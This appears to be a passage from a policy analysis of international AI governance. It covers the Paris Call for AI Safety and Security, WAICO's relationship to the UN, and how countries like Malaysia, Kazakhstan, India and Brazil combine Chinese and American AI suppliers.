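Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's report "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The signatories promise to have their models tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limit on risk. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

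The Call is the most relevant of these offers to frontier risk because some developers have signed it. An alert from OpenAI about its own model would be faster and better informed than one from a government that heard about the problem later. The words "where appropriate" weaken the promise on testing, since a company could decide that testing was inappropriate for the model that most needed it. The Call offers nothing to a country that wants a crop-disease program or a data centre.

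| | What a country can get | Who decides | Main conditions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's plans and centres | Open models, projects and training | Chinese departments and companies, with the partner | Few published; some projects tie the buyer to one supplier | An area of the July plan, with no published limits |
| WAICO | A say in standards, and possibly training | A Council of members | Membership or observer status | Among its aims; no reported power to enforce |
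| US export programme | A complete AI system, perhaps with a loan | US officials choose which packages to back | American export controls | Mostly the security of the systems sold |
| UN panel and dialogue | Scientific advice and a voice | Member states; the experts write their own findings | None beyond UN membership | A main subject, through advice and discussion |
| Paris Call | Alerts about incidents | Each signatory | A voluntary signature | The main subject, without deadlines or limits |

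### Does WAICO rival the UN?

WAICO is based in China and, as Caixin Global (2026) notes, works outside the UN system, so critics could reasonably see it as a competitor to the UN. China denies this. When the government published its own white paper in June 2026, Zhou Haibing of the NDRC said that China supports the UN as the "main channel" of AI governance, according to China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that the original proposal also presented WAICO as a supplement to the UN's work.

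Some of the evidence for China's position is weaker than it looks. The founding agreement says that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but so does the treaty that created NATO, which is not part of the UN. Guterres attended the signing ceremony, which suggests he did not regard the new body as hostile, but a Secretary-General would find it awkward to stay away from a ceremony for 29 UN members.

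WAICO and the UN bodies would mostly do different work. The UN panel writes scientific assessments and the UN dialogue is a forum for discussion, while Guo has described WAICO's focus as practical projects and training. WAICO's reported structure includes nothing like the panel, and it has only a fifth as many members as the UN.

Standards are the most likely exception. The ITU, a UN agency, and other international bodies already write technical standards for AI. 魏 and 周 report that China has drawn up more than 120 international AI standards jointly with other countries and regions. If WAICO's members take their proposals to the existing bodies together, they will have more influence than they would separately, and the UN system will lose nothing. If they adopt their own standards, a company in Brazil or Indonesia might have to build one version of its product for WAICO countries and another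 for everyone else. Chinese suppliers would gain if the WAICO version followed Chinese practice.

BRICS leaders warned against this kind of split in a declaration on AI governance, where they rejected fragmented and duplicate arrangements and called for the UN to remain at the centre, according to Yao. China, Russia and Brazil, all BRICS members, helped to found WAICO a year later. They could argue that WAICO fills a gap because no UN body has the specific job of spreading AI to poorer countries. That is partly true, although the ITU and other UN agencies run projects and courses of this type.

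Chinese scholars share the worry about fragmentation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *China's vision for global AI governance* that governance is fragmenting as development speeds up, and that this threatens peace and trust as well as technical progress. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University argues for improving the global system so that AI becomes a public resource and not a tool of monopoly for a few countries. Neither argument settles whether another organisation would help. A new organisation would help if countries that now have no voice used it to agree on common positions before UN meetings, but it could also take up the time of small countries' few AI officials.

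The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a useful precedent for WAICO. When China founded it, many people in Washington feared it would rival the World Bank. It opened in 2016 and soon began to finance projects jointly with the World Bank, though it also gave China more influence in development lending. But Britain, Germany and France, as founding members, could press for ordinary lending rules. WAICO has no such members, so its relations with the UN will depend more on what China wants.

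The claim that WAICO rivals the UN is premature. China also has good reasons to be sincere in calling the UN the main channel, since developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly and often vote with China. It gives up little by supporting the UN while building an organisation over which it has more control.

### One supplier or several?

A country can get its chips, models and training from different places, so its membership of one country's organisation is a poor guide to what it buys.

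Malaysia is the clearest example. It helped found WAICO and has two cooperation centres with China. The Malaysian company Skyvast runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, and a national laboratory has adapted models from Z.ai, as Zhipu is known internationally, according to Yao. Microsoft has also committed $2.2 billion to cloud and AI services in the country, and the Malaysian group YTL has built data centres with Nvidia's chips. Yao calls the system based on Chinese technology "sovereign". A Malaysian company operates it and the data can stay in the country, which has some value, but Malaysia would still need a foreign supplier to replace the chips.

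**Kazakhstan** has made similar choices. At the Shanghai conference, President Tokayev proposed a "Digital Bridge" with China and wanted to make 2027 a year of joint AI projects. Eight months earlier, Kazakhstan had announced an agreement worth up to $2 billion for advanced Nvidia chips. It could run Chinese open-weight models on these chips, since most of those models work well on Nvidia hardware.

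**India** leans further towards the United States but also spends heavily on its own systems. It belongs to Pax Silica and stayed out of WAICO's founding group, yet it is a member of both the SCO and BRICS, each of which has a Chinese cooperation centre. India is collecting data in more than 22 of its languages through the Bhashini programme and supports a domestic developer, Sarvam AI. Few developing countries have enough engineers to do the same.

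**Brazil** is a WAICO founder and hosts several Chinese projects, including the farms in Apodi and Brasilia. China's State Grid also uses a large AI model to help inspect power lines in Brazil, according to 魏 and 周. President Lula has often criticised the big technology companies' hold on AI, but his government has not simply replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. It plans to invest 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) in AI between 2024 and 2028, which gives it some freedom to choose its suppliers.

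Poorer countries also combine offers, mostly in training. Nigeria has asked for China's help while its universities take part in Google's course, and Ethiopian universities have used both Google's computing service and BAAI's software.

The share of countries that combine suppliers may be lower than these examples suggest, because reporters write more about large countries with several offers than about small ones with only one. Some countries, such as Belarus and Cuba, have little access to American services. A very poor country may also accept whatever a donor provides because it cannot afford the engineers to make different systems work together.

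Governments have the least freedom to combine Chinese and American suppliers when they choose chips. In May 2025, the United States warned that using Huawei's AI chips could break its export rules. A few days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of them, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. The trade ministry then said that Skyvast's project was private and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it. Skyvast went ahead with Chinese chips, and Malaysia kept its access to American ones.
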